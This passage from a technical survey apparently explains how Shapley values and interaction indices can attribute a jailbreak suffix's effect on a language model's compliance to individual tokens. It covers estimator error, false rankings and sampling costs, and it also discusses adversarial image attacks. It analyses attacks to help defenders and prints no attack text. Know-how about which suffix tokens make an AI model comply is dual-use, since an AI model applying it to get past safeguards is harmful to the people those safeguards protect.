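| Best weighted fit to all coalitions | no | no | yes |

Tsai and colleagues argue that the recursive axiom and the condition on smaller groups are less natural than Shapley's original axioms, and that people want a good fit from an explanation. They also found that, for a model that classified 15-word movie reviews, Faith-Shap needed 887 model evaluations on average to reach a given accuracy, compared with 2,781 for Shapley-Taylor and 3,960 for the Shapley interaction index. But they used regression for Faith-Shap and random orders for the other two, so some of this gap probably comes from the estimation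 method.

A good fit can still produce odd scores for single tokens. Suppose each of three tokens adds 1 to the log-odds of compliance, and all three together add a further 9. Shapley-Taylor gives each token 1 and each pair 3. Faith-Shap gives each pair 4.5 and each token −0.5, although adding a token never lowers the log-odds. Dhamdhere and colleagues object to such negative scores in a repaired version of the Shapley interaction index, which subtracts half of each pair's interaction from the Shapley values of its two members. That index also gives each token −0.5 here. Anyone using Faith-Shap to find interactions should therefore also report the ordinary Shapley values, and not rank tokens by its single-token scores.

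### A precedent in image attacks

Researchers had already applied these ideas to attacks on image classifiers. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels that makes a classifier choose the wrong category. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, treated the changes to individual pixels as players. A coalition keeps some of the changes and restores the original pixels everywhere else. Its value is

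z(S) = g_t(x_S) − g_ℓ(x_S)

where x_S is the resulting image, g_t is the network's score for the category the attacker wants, and g_ℓ is its score for the true category. These are the scores before the network converts them to probabilities, so z is the log of the ratio between the two probabilities. The setting is simpler than a suffix in one respect: the original image supplies an obvious replacement for each missing change, whereas no filler token is certain to be neutral.

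In a separate game, Wang and colleagues divided each image into 64 regions and measured how large a perturbation the attack needs when it may alter only some of them. They compared an attack that limits the overall size of the perturbation with one that limits the largest change to any pixel. The regions had similar Shapley values under both attacks, although the perturbations looked different. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average overlap was between 0.68 and 0.76 for the Shapley values and between 0.47 and 0.67 for the sizes of the changes. Each average came from only ten images.

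To study interactions, they used the first game and compared a group's Shapley value when it acts as one player with the sum of its members' separate Shapley values:

I[S] = φ′_S − Σ_{i ∈ S} φ_i

They began with blocks of 4 × 4 pixels and merged four neighbouring blocks whenever the absolute value of I[S] was high enough. They then merged neighbouring groups in the same way until each component had 64 blocks. To keep the calculation manageable, they estimated marginal contributions from gradients and considered only neighbours.

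The components did not correspond to recognisable parts of the image. One covered a girl's neck, some of her hair and other unrelated areas. More of the components lay mainly on the pictured object in networks that had undergone adversarial training (training on perturbed images to make a network more robust). In three networks on each of two datasets, the share was 56% to 69% after ordinary training and 79% to 90% after adversarial training.

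Wang and colleagues also checked whether each component mainly lowered the score of the true category or raised that of the attacker's category. The share of components that mainly lowered the true category's score was 15 to 25 percentage points higher after adversarial training in all six comparisons. One could similarly check whether a group of suffix tokens mainly makes refusal less likely or a compliant opening more likely.

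However, their interaction measure would be a poor choice for a suffix. In the running example, merging a and b gives a player that works without c, so its value is 1, and I[ab] = 1 − 5/6 = 1/6. Merging b and c gives a player that still needs a, so I[bc] = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The substitutes b and c therefore get the same positive score as the pairs ab and ac, which work jointly. Aleandri and Dall'Aglio, who discuss the same formula under the name profitability index, give another example where the formula is positive for two players whose Shapley interaction index is negative.

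The measure can't separate joint from redundant effects in general, because it is computed only from Shapley values, which are the same for a game and its dual. If two tokens account for a suffix's whole effect, I[S] is 0 whether the attack needs both tokens or works with either one. The pixel grouping used only the measure's absolute value, so the reported differences between networks don't depend on its sign, but the method may have missed some strong interactions.

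### Cancellation, and too many groups

The Shapley interaction index has the right sign when a pair always works jointly or is always redundant. Many pairs do both, depending on which other tokens are present. Suppose a suffix has three tokens and any two are enough for it to work. With the third token absent, the suffix works only with both members of a pair, so the discrete derivative is +1. With the third token present, either member is enough, and the derivative is −1. The average is 0 for all three pairs, and each token has a Shapley value of 1/3. A suffix in which each token independently adds 1/3 has the same Shapley values and interaction indices.

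The same cancellation occurs whenever a suffix needs any q tokens from a group of k, unless q is 1 or k. The discrete derivative of a pair is +1 when q − 2 of the others are present and −1 when q − 1 are, and the index gives both sizes the same weight. The Banzhaf interaction index averages the discrete derivative with equal weight on every coalition, as the Banzhaf value does with marginal contributions. For a group of five, four indices give each pair the scores below.

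| Tokens needed | Shapley interaction | Banzhaf interaction | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | −0.25 | −0.125 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| 2 of 5 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 3 of 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 4 of 5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Shapley-Taylor does worst in this test. If no token works alone, the pairs share the total effect, and by symmetry each gets 1/10, however much redundancy there is. Dhamdhere and colleagues regard this as a strength in majority games, because the index reveals that such games depend entirely on interaction. For a defender it is a weakness, because the index is the same in the second row, where stopping the attack takes four deletions, as in the last, where it takes one. Faith-Shap and the Banzhaf index distinguish all five cases, although both give 0 when three tokens are enough.

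Tsai and colleagues give an example where the indices differ in sign. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person contributes 1, and each pair loses 0.1 through friction, so we would expect a pairwise interaction of about −0.1. Faith-Shap gives −0.091, the Shapley interaction index gives 0, and Shapley-Taylor gives +0.1. The two-person minimum causes the difference. A pair's discrete derivative is 1.9 when nobody else is present, −1.1 with one other person, and −0.1 with two or more. The Shapley interaction index averages these values over the ten possible numbers of other people, which gives exactly 0.

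An analyst who has the individual derivatives can avoid some of this by averaging the positive and negative ones separately, or by reporting an average for each coalition size. When any two of three tokens are enough, a pair would then get +1/2 and −1/2 instead of a single 0. This at least doubles the length of the explanation, but it shows that the pair's interaction depends on which other tokens are present.

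Allowing larger groups also helps. According to *INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025), Faith-Shap up to order k is fully reliable only if there are no interactions among more than k inputs, because it otherwise blurs larger interactions into smaller ones. But the number of groups to test grows quickly with their size. A twenty-token suffix has 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 4,845 groups of four. Even if no pair interacted, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag nine or ten pairs on average.

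An analyst who has already scored every coalition can compute all these indices without further runs. With only a sample of coalitions, larger groups are harder to estimate. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) show that, for one standard estimator, the upper bound on the variance grows in proportion to nˢ⁻¹ for groups of s ≥ 2 tokens. With twenty tokens, triples would need about twenty times as many coalitions as pairs to keep the same bound.

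Dhamdhere and colleagues reduced the computation for long texts by selecting a few influential words and computing interactions only among those. Choosing ten of twenty tokens would leave 45 pairs and 1,024 coalitions. But this selection could discard the tokens that matter for redundancy, because tokens that can substitute for each other lower each other's individual scores. Discarded tokens that stay in the prompt can also hide a substitute's effect, as they do in the sliding-window method. It would be safer to select tokens using several scores, then check whether the suffix still works with only those tokens and whether it fails without them.

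## Estimating Shapley values by sampling orders

Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating 1,024 coalitions for a suffix of ten tokens, which is practical for many analysts, but 1,048,576 for a suffix of twenty, which is practical for few. The usual alternative is permutation sampling, which averages a token's marginal contributions over a few hundred or a few thousand randomly chosen orders in which the tokens could arrive, rather than over every possible order. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to Mann and Shapley's 1960 work on voting in the electoral college. *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* (Castro, Gómez and Tejada, 2009) developed it for cooperative games in general.

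### The procedure

1. Score the bare request and the request with the full suffix.
2. Draw an order of the n tokens at random, with all n! orders equally likely.
3. Add the tokens one at a time in that order, each in its original place in the prompt, and score the model after each addition.
4. Record each change in the score as the contribution of the token just added.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for m orders, then average each token's contributions.

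The score after one token is added is also the score before the next one is added, so each model call is used to calculate two tokens' contributions. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this halves the number of calls compared with scoring every contribution separately. A single order also gives a contribution for every token. An order of twenty tokens passes through 21 coalitions, but the first and last are the same in every order, so each order needs only 19 new calls. In shapiq, a software library that implements the procedure, the budget is the number of coalitions to score, and a budget of 2,000 is enough for about 105 orders of twenty tokens.

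Sampling saves little for short suffixes. Each order of ten tokens takes nine new calls, so 114 orders take about as many calls as scoring every coalition. With twenty tokens, it takes about 55,000 orders to match the number of calls needed to score every coalition.

The estimate for token i is

φ̂_i = (1/m) Σ_j [v(P_j ∪ {i}) − v(P_j)]

where P_j is the set of tokens that come before i in the jth order. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over all the samples one might have drawn. A token's Shapley value is by definition its average contribution over all orders, so its expected contribution in one random order is exactly φ_i. Averaging m such contributions leaves the expected value unchanged. The argument holds however the tokens interact.

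The estimates satisfy efficiency in every sample, because the contributions in any one order add up to v(N) − v(∅). A null token also always gets exactly 0. But the estimates can violate symmetry. Suppose we draw four orders for the running example, in which a needs either b or c, and get abc, bac, cba and abc again. Token a is pivotal in the second and third orders and b in the other two, so the estimates for a, b and c are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. They add up to 1, but b gets half the credit and c gets none, even though b and c play the same role. Since the total is correct in every sample, it is no evidence that the individual estimates are accurate.

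Any single order gives the correct total for the whole suffix, and sometimes for blocks of tokens within it. *Shapley Values* (Mayer and Wüthrich, 2025) proves that if the score is a sum of separate parts, each depending on its own block, then every order gives each block its correct total. Suppose three tokens together raise the log-odds of compliance by 4, and two others raise them by 2 when either is present. In every order, the first block's contributions add up to 4 and the second's to 2. Sampling more orders only improves the estimate of how each total is divided among the block's tokens. Comparing a block's total across a few orders is therefore a test for interactions that takes little compute. If the total changes, the block interacts with tokens outside it.

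### How large the error can be

The estimate is the average of the token's contributions in m independently sampled orders, so its standard error is σ/√m, where σ² is the variance of the contribution across orders. Halving the standard error takes four times as many orders. By the central limit theorem, which Castro and colleagues used for their error estimate, the estimate is approximately normally distributed when m is large, so about 95% of estimates should fall within 1.96σ/√m of the true value.

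Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, object that the theorem describes what happens as m goes to infinity. Nobody can say how far off it is at a given m without knowing the distribution of the contributions. They replace it with two inequalities that hold for any number of orders. To keep the error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, Chebyshev's inequality requires

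m ≥ σ² / (δε²)

and Hoeffding's inequality requires

m ≥ ln(2/δ) r² / (2ε²)

where r is the range of the contributions, the largest possible value minus the smallest. An analyst rarely knows σ² in advance but often knows r. If all one knows is the range, the variance could be as large as r²/4, and Saavedra-Nieves (2022), in *Sampling techniques for the approximation of solutions for TU games*, notes that Hoeffding's inequality then requires fewer orders whenever δ is 0.23 or less.

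A token that is pivotal in one order out of twenty and contributes nothing in the rest has a Shapley value of 0.05. The variance of its contribution across orders is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. We want to estimate the Shapley value to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

| Method | What it requires | Orders |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | the variance | 73 |
| Chebyshev | the variance | 380 |
| Hoeffding | the range, here 1 | 738 |

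In this case the normal approximation is good enough, since an exact calculation shows that 73 orders miss the target only about 3% of the time. The objection has more force in practice, because an analyst has to estimate the variance from the same orders. If the token is not pivotal in any of them, the estimated value and variance are both 0, and the confidence interval contains only 0, which is wrong.

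These counts are for one token. To cover all n tokens at once, one can add up their separate chances of a large error, which amounts to replacing δ by δ/n. Ushioda, Tanaka and Matsui (2021), in *Monte Carlo Methods for Calculating Shapley-Shubik Power Index in Weighted Majority Games*, derive the resulting count for voting games, where contributions are 0 or 1:

m ≥ ln(2n/δ) / (2ε²)

*Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) extends the same argument to contributions with a range of any width r, which multiplies the number of orders by r². For twenty tokens, with r = 1, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives ln(800)/0.005, or 1,337 orders. At 19 calls per order, that takes 25,403 calls, 2.4% of the number of coalitions. If adding a token can also lower the score, contributions lie between −1 and 1, so r is 2 and the analyst needs four times as many orders. That means 5,348 orders, or 101,612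 calls.

Caching saves some calls, because different orders pass through some of the same coalitions. For instance, there are only twenty coalitions of one token and twenty of nineteen, so later orders mostly repeat them. With 1,337 orders, caching would reduce the number of calls from 25,403 to about 18,800, one for each distinct coalition.

An error of 0.05 is large for a suffix of twenty tokens. If all of them are necessary, each is worth exactly 0.05, and an analyst could not use the guarantee to tell any of them from a token that does nothing. Guaranteeing an error of 0.01 takes 25 times as many orders and about 635,000 calls, which is 61% of the calls needed for exact values. If contributions can be negative, it takes about 2.5 million calls, so scoring every coalition would be better.

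The bounds are conservative, however. When all twenty tokens are necessary, the standard error after 1,337 orders is 0.006, so most errors are far smaller than the guaranteed 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst distribution with the given range, in which contributions of 0 and 1 are equally common. If each order credits exactly one token, at most two tokens can have contributions distributed this way.

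The number of calls also depends on how one measures the error. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, bound the Euclidean distance between the list of estimates and the list of true values. They do this by requiring each of the n estimates to be more accurate by a factor of √n, which takes n times as many orders. For twenty tokens with contributions between 0 and 1, that would mean about 508,000 calls.

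This is far too pessimistic when each order credits one token. The credit that a token with value φ_i receives in one order then has variance φ_i(1 − φ_i), and these variances add up to less than 1 however many tokens there are. The average squared distance is therefore below 1/m, and 400 orders bring its square root below 0.05. Ushioda and colleagues use the same structure to bound the total credit that goes to the wrong tokens. Keeping that total below 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 3,372 orders for twenty tokens, or about 64,000 calls.

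### Joint and redundant groups

If a suffix depends entirely on one joint or redundant group of k tokens, each order credits exactly one pivotal token. Every member is equally likely to be that token, so its contribution is 1 with probability 1/k and 0 otherwise. Since 0 and 1 are their own squares, the average squared contribution is also 1/k, and the variance is

1/k − 1/k² = (k − 1)/k²

After m orders the standard error is √(k − 1)/(k√m). Dividing by the true value of 1/k gives the relative error:

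√((k − 1)/m)

| Group size k | Shapley value | Variance | Standard error, 100 orders | Relative error, 100 orders | Orders for a relative error of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.050 | 10% | 100 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.040 | 20% | 400 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.030 | 30% | 900 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.022 | 44% | 1,900 |

The standard error falls as the group grows, but the Shapley value being estimated falls faster. Reporting only the standard error could therefore make the estimates for a group of twenty look like the most accurate in the table, even though their error is the largest relative to the values they estimate.

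Joint and redundant groups have the same Shapley values and the same variance, and they don't differ in any finer feature of the credits either, such as how often two tokens get nearly equal counts. In both cases, each order gives the credit to one of the k tokens, and each token is equally likely to receive it. The same is true if any q of the k tokens are enough, because each token is equally likely to be the qth to arrive.

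The pivotal token's average position in the order does differ. In a suffix of n tokens, the qth member of a group of k arrives on average at position q(n + 1)/(k + 1). For a group of five among twenty tokens, that is position 3.5 if the attack needs one member, 10.5 if it needs three, and 17.5 if it needs all five. With only 25 orders, the average position has a standard error of about 0.5 to 0.7, so it easily separates these cases. The averaging step discards the positions even though the sampling has already found them, so an analyst should save each one along with the pivotal token's identity. The average position shows whether the suffix starts to work early or late, but it does not determine the structure, since a larger group with a different requirement can have the same average.

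### False rankings

Tokens that contribute equally rarely get equal estimates. With 100 sampled orders, two tokens that are both necessary get the same estimate only if each is pivotal exactly 50 times, which has a probability of about 8%. Drawing more orders makes the gap between the estimates smaller but an exact tie even less likely, so a ranking will nearly always put one token above the other.

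With larger groups, chance differences between the estimates can look real. If all twenty tokens of a suffix are necessary, each is pivotal five times on average in 100 orders. By chance, the token that is pivotal most often typically is so about nine times, and the one that is pivotal least often once or twice. Their estimates are then about 0.09 and 0.01 or 0.02, although both have a Shapley value of 0.05. One token would appear to have several times the influence of the other, and a defender who deleted the "top five" would be deleting five tokens at random. Deleting any five disables this suffix, but the same estimates could come from a suffix in which any one of the twenty tokens is enough, and that suffix would still work after the deletion.

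Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, measured how much token rankings change between runs. They used classifiers built on BERT, an earlier language model, and ran each estimate with five random seeds on 500 restaurant reviews and 500 sentence pairs. With 25 orders per text, two runs shared on average 3.4 of their top five tokens for the reviews and 3.5 for the sentence pairs. The rank correlations between runs were 0.84 and 0.75, where 1 means the same ranking. Rankings were less stable for longer texts, and the decline was already marked at twenty tokens.

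Yang and colleagues conclude from the same experiments that a low squared error does not make an explanation reliable for someone reading the ranking. A regression-based estimator with only 25 coalitions per review had a mean squared difference between runs of 0.00 to two decimal places, but the rank correlation was 0.04, which is close to no agreement. *Antithetic Sampling for Top-K Shapley Identification* similarly reports that the methods that best estimate all the values are not always the best at identifying the top few players.

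One remedy is to test the differences before reporting a ranking. If adding tokens never turns success back into failure, the credit of token i minus that of token j is 1, −1 or 0 in each order. When the two tokens have the same true value φ, the difference between their estimates has a standard error of √(2φ/m), where m is the number of orders sampled. For tokens worth 0.05 and 100 orders, this is 0.032. The gap of roughly 0.08 between the highest and lowest estimates is then about 2.5 standard errors, which would be significant in an ordinary test at the 5% level. But the analyst has picked the most extreme of 190 pairs, so the test has to allow for that choice.

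*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) builds such tests into the sampling. One of its algorithms, StableSHAP, starts with 100 samples for every input, then draws more only for inputs whose place near the top is still in doubt. In one example, the highest-ranked input led by such a wide margin that it needed only the first 100. With the same total number of samples, the method generally misranked fewer inputs than ordinary sampling.

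The savings would probably be smaller for suffixes, because each order already yields a contribution for every token, and concentrating on two tokens gives up part of that advantage. A test also cannot rank tokens with equal Shapley values, however many orders it uses, so it would be sensible to set a maximum number of orders beforehand and report any tokens still unranked as tied.

We could also force tokens with equal Shapley values to have equal estimates. Ushioda and colleagues do this for weighted voting, where each player has a known number of votes. If a player is pivotal in an order, swapping it with the next heavier player makes the heavier one pivotal. Their algorithm follows these swaps and shares the credit for each order among several players, so players with equal values always get equal estimates. The number of orders needed to bound all the errors at once no longer depends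 on the number of players.

Suffix tokens have no known weights, so this algorithm does not apply to them directly. But if separate evidence shows that k tokens are interchangeable, their estimates can be averaged. If those tokens account for the suffix's whole effect, the average is exactly 1/k after a single order, because their credits add up to 1. Using the estimates themselves as evidence that the tokens are interchangeable would be circular. Similar estimates from a few dozen orders are weak evidence that tokens are equal, and averaging them would hide any real difference.

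### Tokens that never get credit

Sampling can also miss a token altogether. When one required token has four substitutes, each substitute has a Shapley value of 0.05, so it is pivotal in one order out of twenty. The probability that a given substitute is never pivotal in 50 orders is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077

or about 8%. The probability that this happens to at least one of the four is about 28%. The estimate for that token is exactly 0, the same as for a token that has no effect.

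More substitutes make this worse. With nine, each has a Shapley value of only 0.011, and any given one has a 57% chance of getting no credit in 50 sampled orders. An analyst would miss about five of the nine on average and could easily conclude that the attack has only four substitutes.

An estimate of zero should therefore come with an upper limit. If a token is never pivotal in m orders, values up to about 3/m remain plausible at the 95% level. After 50 orders the limit is about 0.06, which is too high to rule out any of the substitutes above. For a particular token worth 0.05, the chance of missing it falls to 1% after 90 orders.

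An estimate of zero doesn't justify dropping a token from the study to save model calls, because tokens that can substitute for each other are the most likely to get a zero by chance.

### Finding the pivotal token sooner

Many of the 19 calls in an order may be unnecessary. If the score is yes-or-no and adding a token never undoes a success, the score can't change after the first success, so the analyst can stop there and record 0 for the remaining tokens. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026) similarly skips calculations when a player's contribution is known to be zero, which saves time without changing the estimate.

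Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, introduced a looser version for measuring what each training example adds to a model. The method stops evaluating an order once the score is within a chosen tolerance of v(N) and treats all later contributions in that order as zero. This works well for training data because the first few hundred examples usually matter much more than later ones.

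Suffixes don't necessarily behave like that. With a redundant group, the first success usually comes early, so stopping there saves many calls. With a joint group, it comes only when the last member is added. For a suffix of twenty tokens, the average number of calls per order is as follows.

| Group size | Any one enough | All needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.0 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 17.3 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 18.6 |
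| 20 | 1.0 | 19.0 |

If all twenty tokens are necessary, early stopping saves no computation. An analyst who estimates the computation needed from a redundant suffix could find that the next suffix needs nineteen times as much.

Stopping early also introduces a bias if the score changes later. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) says that the tolerance limits this bias. That is true if the score stays within the tolerance from then on, but it does not for the earlier suffix that works only with the subsets {f}, {d, e}, {e, f} and {d, e, f}. In the order f, d, e, that suffix succeeds with f, fails when d is added and succeeds again with e. Early stopping counts only the first success. Over all six orders, it gives d, e and f average credits of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, while the true Shapley values are 0, 1/2 and 1/2. The credits for d and e are each off by 1/6, even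 though the tolerance is zero.

Bisection works equally well for joint and redundant groups. Instead of adding tokens one at a time, one jumps to the middle of the order and asks on which side the pivotal token lies:

1. Score the first ten tokens of the order together.
2. If the suffix works, the pivotal token is among those ten. If it fails, the pivotal token is among the other ten.
3. Score the coalition that ends halfway through the remaining stretch, and keep halving until one token is left.

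With 20 tokens, each order takes at most five calls, because 20 is between 2⁴ = 16 and 2⁵ = 32. The 1,337 orders from earlier then need at most 6,685 calls instead of 25,403, and the estimates are identical to those from walking through each order token by token. Early stopping takes fewer calls only when a suffix is so redundant that the pivotal token is nearly always among the first few to arrive.

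Bisection depends on the same condition, that adding a token never turns success into failure. If the condition doesn't hold, the search still finds a place where failure turns into success, but it may miss others, and it never records a negative contribution. The credits still add up to 1, so checking the total would not reveal the mistake. Before relying on bisection, an analyst could test twenty or thirty orders in full, one token at a time, and look for any failure that follows a success. Finding none would make frequent failures of this kind unlikely, but would not rule them out entirely.

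Neither shortcut suits a score that rises gradually. When the score is a probability, every token may contribute a little, so one has to score every step to record all the contributions. Bisection could find the token that pushes the probability above one half, but that means analysing a different game with a yes-or-no score.

### Random replies add a second error

All the counts so far assume that a coalition gets the same score every time. If the model answers partly at random, noise in the scores adds to the error from sampling orders. *MeClear* (2026), which divides credit among the stored memories of a language-model agent, treats the measured scores as fixed and bounds only the sampling error. Under that approach, the guarantee for 1,337 orders applies to the measured scores, not to the model's average behaviour.

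The noise can easily be the larger of the two. Suppose v(S) is the probability of compliance, and the analyst estimates it from one reply, scored 1 or 0. A reply has variance p(1 − p), where p is that probability, and a marginal contribution is the difference between two replies. Its variance over random orders is therefore

variance from the orders + average of [p(1 − p) + p′(1 − p′)]

where p and p′ are the probabilities before and after the token arrives. Consider a token that has no effect, in a suffix where the model complies half the time whichever tokens are present. The orders contribute no variance, but the replies contribute 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. After 100 orders, the standard error is 0.07. A useless token can then easily get a higher estimate than a necessary token in a group of twenty, which is worth only 0.05.

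Scoring each coalition several times or drawing more orders reduces the noise. For a fixed number of replies, drawing more orders is better. Ten times as many orders divide the variance from both noisy replies and the sampling of orders by ten, whereas ten replies per coalition divide only the variance from noisy replies by ten. An exact calculation already includes every coalition, so only repeated replies can reduce its error.

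It also matters when one reuses a reply. Naudot and colleagues showed that drawing a new reply each time a coalition appears in the formula breaks efficiency, so they stored one score per coalition permanently. When sampling orders, one can instead reuse replies only within an order. The score after adding one token is also the starting score for the next, so the intermediate scores cancel. When the same coalition appears in a later order, one draws a new reply. Each order's credits then add up to the difference between its own final and initial scores, and the noise averages out as the number of orders grows, unlike with permanent caching.

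With new replies for every order, Hoeffding's inequality covers both errors at once. The contributions now range from −1 to 1 even if no token lowers the true probability of compliance, because a refusal can follow a compliant reply by chance. The larger count of 5,348 orders therefore applies. An order of twenty tokens takes 21 new replies, including those for the bare request and the full suffix, so the total is about 112,000 replies, or about a ninth of the number needed to score every coalition once.

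Bisection is unreliable when replies are random, because an unusual first reply sends the search into the wrong half, and all the credit for that order goes to a token that may have nothing to do with the attack. In a full walk, one unusual reply changes the contributions of two neighbouring tokens by equal and opposite amounts, and such errors average out. Repeating each comparison in a bisection and taking the majority reduces the risk, but when the probability of compliance is close to one half, even many repetitions may not give a stable answer. First-token probabilities avoid most of this randomness, so an analyst with access to them could bisect much more reliably by applying a fixed cutoff.

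## Estimators that reuse samples or model interactions

In permutation sampling, each model call helps estimate the Shapley values of at most two tokens. Several newer estimators produce more accurate estimates from the same number of calls. Some choose token orders whose errors partly cancel. Others fit a simpler function to the scores and compute that function's Shapley values.

### An order and its reverse

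Paired sampling uses each random order together with its reverse. Each of the other tokens comes before token i in exactly one of the two orders, so averaging the two orders splits the effect of each pair of tokens correctly. Suppose tokens d and e have a joint dividend of 0.4. The token that comes later in the first order gets the whole 0.4, and the other gets it in the reverse order, so each averages 0.2, its correct share.

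Mayer and Wüthrich prove the general result that if no interaction involves more than two tokens, any order of the tokens and its reverse together give every token's exact Shapley value. The manual of the SHAP software had stated this, but they could find no proof. For a suffix of twenty tokens, the two orders take 38 calls in addition to those for the bare request and the full suffix.

The result also holds for part of a suffix. If some tokens interact only in pairs and only with each other, one pair of orders gives their exact values, however the other tokens interact. In an example with five inputs, one pair of orders gave the exact values for the two inputs of this kind, −0.8153 and −0.1830. The other three had more complex interactions, and the estimate for one of them was 1.48 when its true value was 0.60.

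In the running example, where a needs b or c, the set of all three tokens has a nonzero dividend, so one pair of orders is not enough to give the exact Shapley values. In the order a, b, c, b gets the credit, and in the reverse order a gets it, so the estimates for a, b and c are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. If different pairs of orders give different estimates, as they do here, either the suffix contains an interaction among three or more tokens or the scores are noisy.

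### How much pairing helps in larger groups

Suppose a suffix depends entirely on a joint group of k tokens. Each order credits the last member to arrive, and the reverse order credits the member that came first. These are always different tokens. The average credit of a given token over the two orders is therefore 1/2 with probability 2/k and 0 otherwise, so its variance is

(1/4)(2/k) − 1/k² = (k − 2)/(2k²)

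Two independent orders would give a variance of (k − 1)/(2k²). At an equal number of orders, pairing thus multiplies the variance by

(k − 2)/(k − 1)

The same holds for a redundant group, where each order credits the first member to arrive.

| Group size k | Variance with pairing, relative to independent orders | Orders for a relative error of 10%, independent | Orders for a relative error of 10%, paired |
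|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 100 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 200 | 100 |
| 5 | 3/4 | 400 | 300 |
| 10 | 8/9 | 900 | 800 |
| 20 | 18/19 | 1,900 | 1,800 |

Pairing reduces the number of token orderings needed by about a hundred, regardless of group size. This removes nearly all the orderings for a group of two tokens but hardly any for a group of twenty.

Pairing an order with its reverse can even increase the variance. If any three of five tokens are enough for the attack to succeed, the pivotal token is the third to arrive, and the same token is third in the reverse order. The second order therefore adds no information, and the variance is twice that of two independent orders. The same happens whenever an attack needs a bare majority of an odd-sized group of tokens.

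### KernelSHAP: fitting a weighted sum

Lundberg and Lee introduced KernelSHAP along with SHAP. It makes a weighted fit with one number for each token, which Faith-Shap extends by adding numbers for larger groups. When the fit covers all coalitions, the best-fitting numbers are the Shapley values, and KernelSHAP estimates them from a sample of coalitions. The weights are largest for the smallest and largest coalitions. If coalitions are sampled with probabilities proportional to these weights, each draw counts equally in the fit.

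Each score now affects the estimate of every token, but KernelSHAP lacks some guarantees. In permutation sampling, a token that has no effect gets exactly 0 in every sampled order, while KernelSHAP's fit can give it a small nonzero value by chance. KernelSHAP's estimates are also not strictly unbiased. Mayer and Wüthrich point out that a random sample may contain too few different coalitions to determine the fit at all. In their experiments, the bias was negligible, and the error fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, as it does for permutation sampling.

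The paired version scores each coalition S together with its complement, N \ S. To see what this does to a pair of tokens with a dividend of 1, let x be 1 if S contains the first token and 0 otherwise, and let y be the same for the second. The pair adds xy to the score of S and (1 − x)(1 − y) to the score of the complement. The difference is

xy − (1 − x)(1 − y) = x + y − 1

The product cancels, so an additive fit can match what remains exactly. If twenty tokens interact only in pairs, any 19 linearly independent coalitions and their complements therefore give exact Shapley values in 38 calls, the same number as one order and its reverse. The products do not cancel when three tokens interact.

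Mayer and Wüthrich also prove that pairing never increases KernelSHAP's variance in large samples. But they compare n pairs with n single coalitions, so the paired version uses twice as many model calls. With the same number of calls, pairing can still increase the variance. For example, if an attack works whenever any three of its five tokens are present, it works with exactly one of a coalition and its complement, so the first score determines the second.

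Neither paired orders nor paired KernelSHAP was clearly better in their experiments. In a game with ten players, paired orders had smaller errors for the same number of samples. But a pair of orders takes about ten times as many calls as a pair of coalitions, and KernelSHAP had smaller errors once the comparison was adjusted for this.

### PolySHAP: adding interactions to the fit

An additive function is a crude model of a suffix whose tokens work jointly. PolySHAP, by Fumagalli and colleagues, adds a coefficient for each group of tokens in a chosen list, such as all pairs or all groups of up to three, and includes it only when the whole group is present. After the fit, each token gets its own coefficient plus an equal share of the coefficient of every group it belongs to, just as the Shapley value divides dividends. Scoring every coalition gives exact Shapley values, whichever groups are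 on the list.

The fit needs at least as many coalitions as it has coefficients. For twenty tokens, that means at least 210 coalitions if the model includes all pairs, 1,350 if it includes groups of up to three, and 6,195 if it includes groups of up to four.

Fumagalli and colleagues prove that KernelSHAP with paired coalitions gives exactly the same Shapley estimates as a fit that includes all pairwise interactions, provided the sample is large enough to determine both. Pairing thus has the same effect as adding 190 coefficients, without the need to estimate them. The result applies to every game, including those with larger interactions, where neither fit is exact. In their experiments, fits of order three and order four also coincided under pairing, and they conjecture that this pattern continues.

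They compared the estimators on 15 games, with 30 inputs from each and budgets from n + 1 to at most 20,000 calls. The language game used 14-word excerpts from film reviews. Its score came from DistilBERT, a small language model that classified each excerpt as positive or negative. The table gives the mean squared errors for that game in units of 10⁻⁵. The method in the last row fits decision trees and then corrects their errors.

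| Estimator | Unpaired | Paired |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 63 | 57 |
| KernelSHAP | 15 | 10 |
| PolySHAP, order two | 5.3 | 10 |
| PolySHAP, order three | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| PolySHAP, order four | 350 | 7.5 |
| Decision trees with correction | 6.5 | 4.1 |

Pairing reduced the error of permutation sampling by only a tenth here, compared with 86% on a housing dataset with eight features. This probably means many interactions between words involve more than two of them. The order-two fit was better without pairing, probably because a coalition and its complement carry less information than two independent coalitions once the fit includes pairwise interactions.

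Fitting too many coefficients can make the estimates less accurate. The fourth-order fit has 1,470 coefficients for 14 words, and without pairing its error was more than five times that of permutation sampling.

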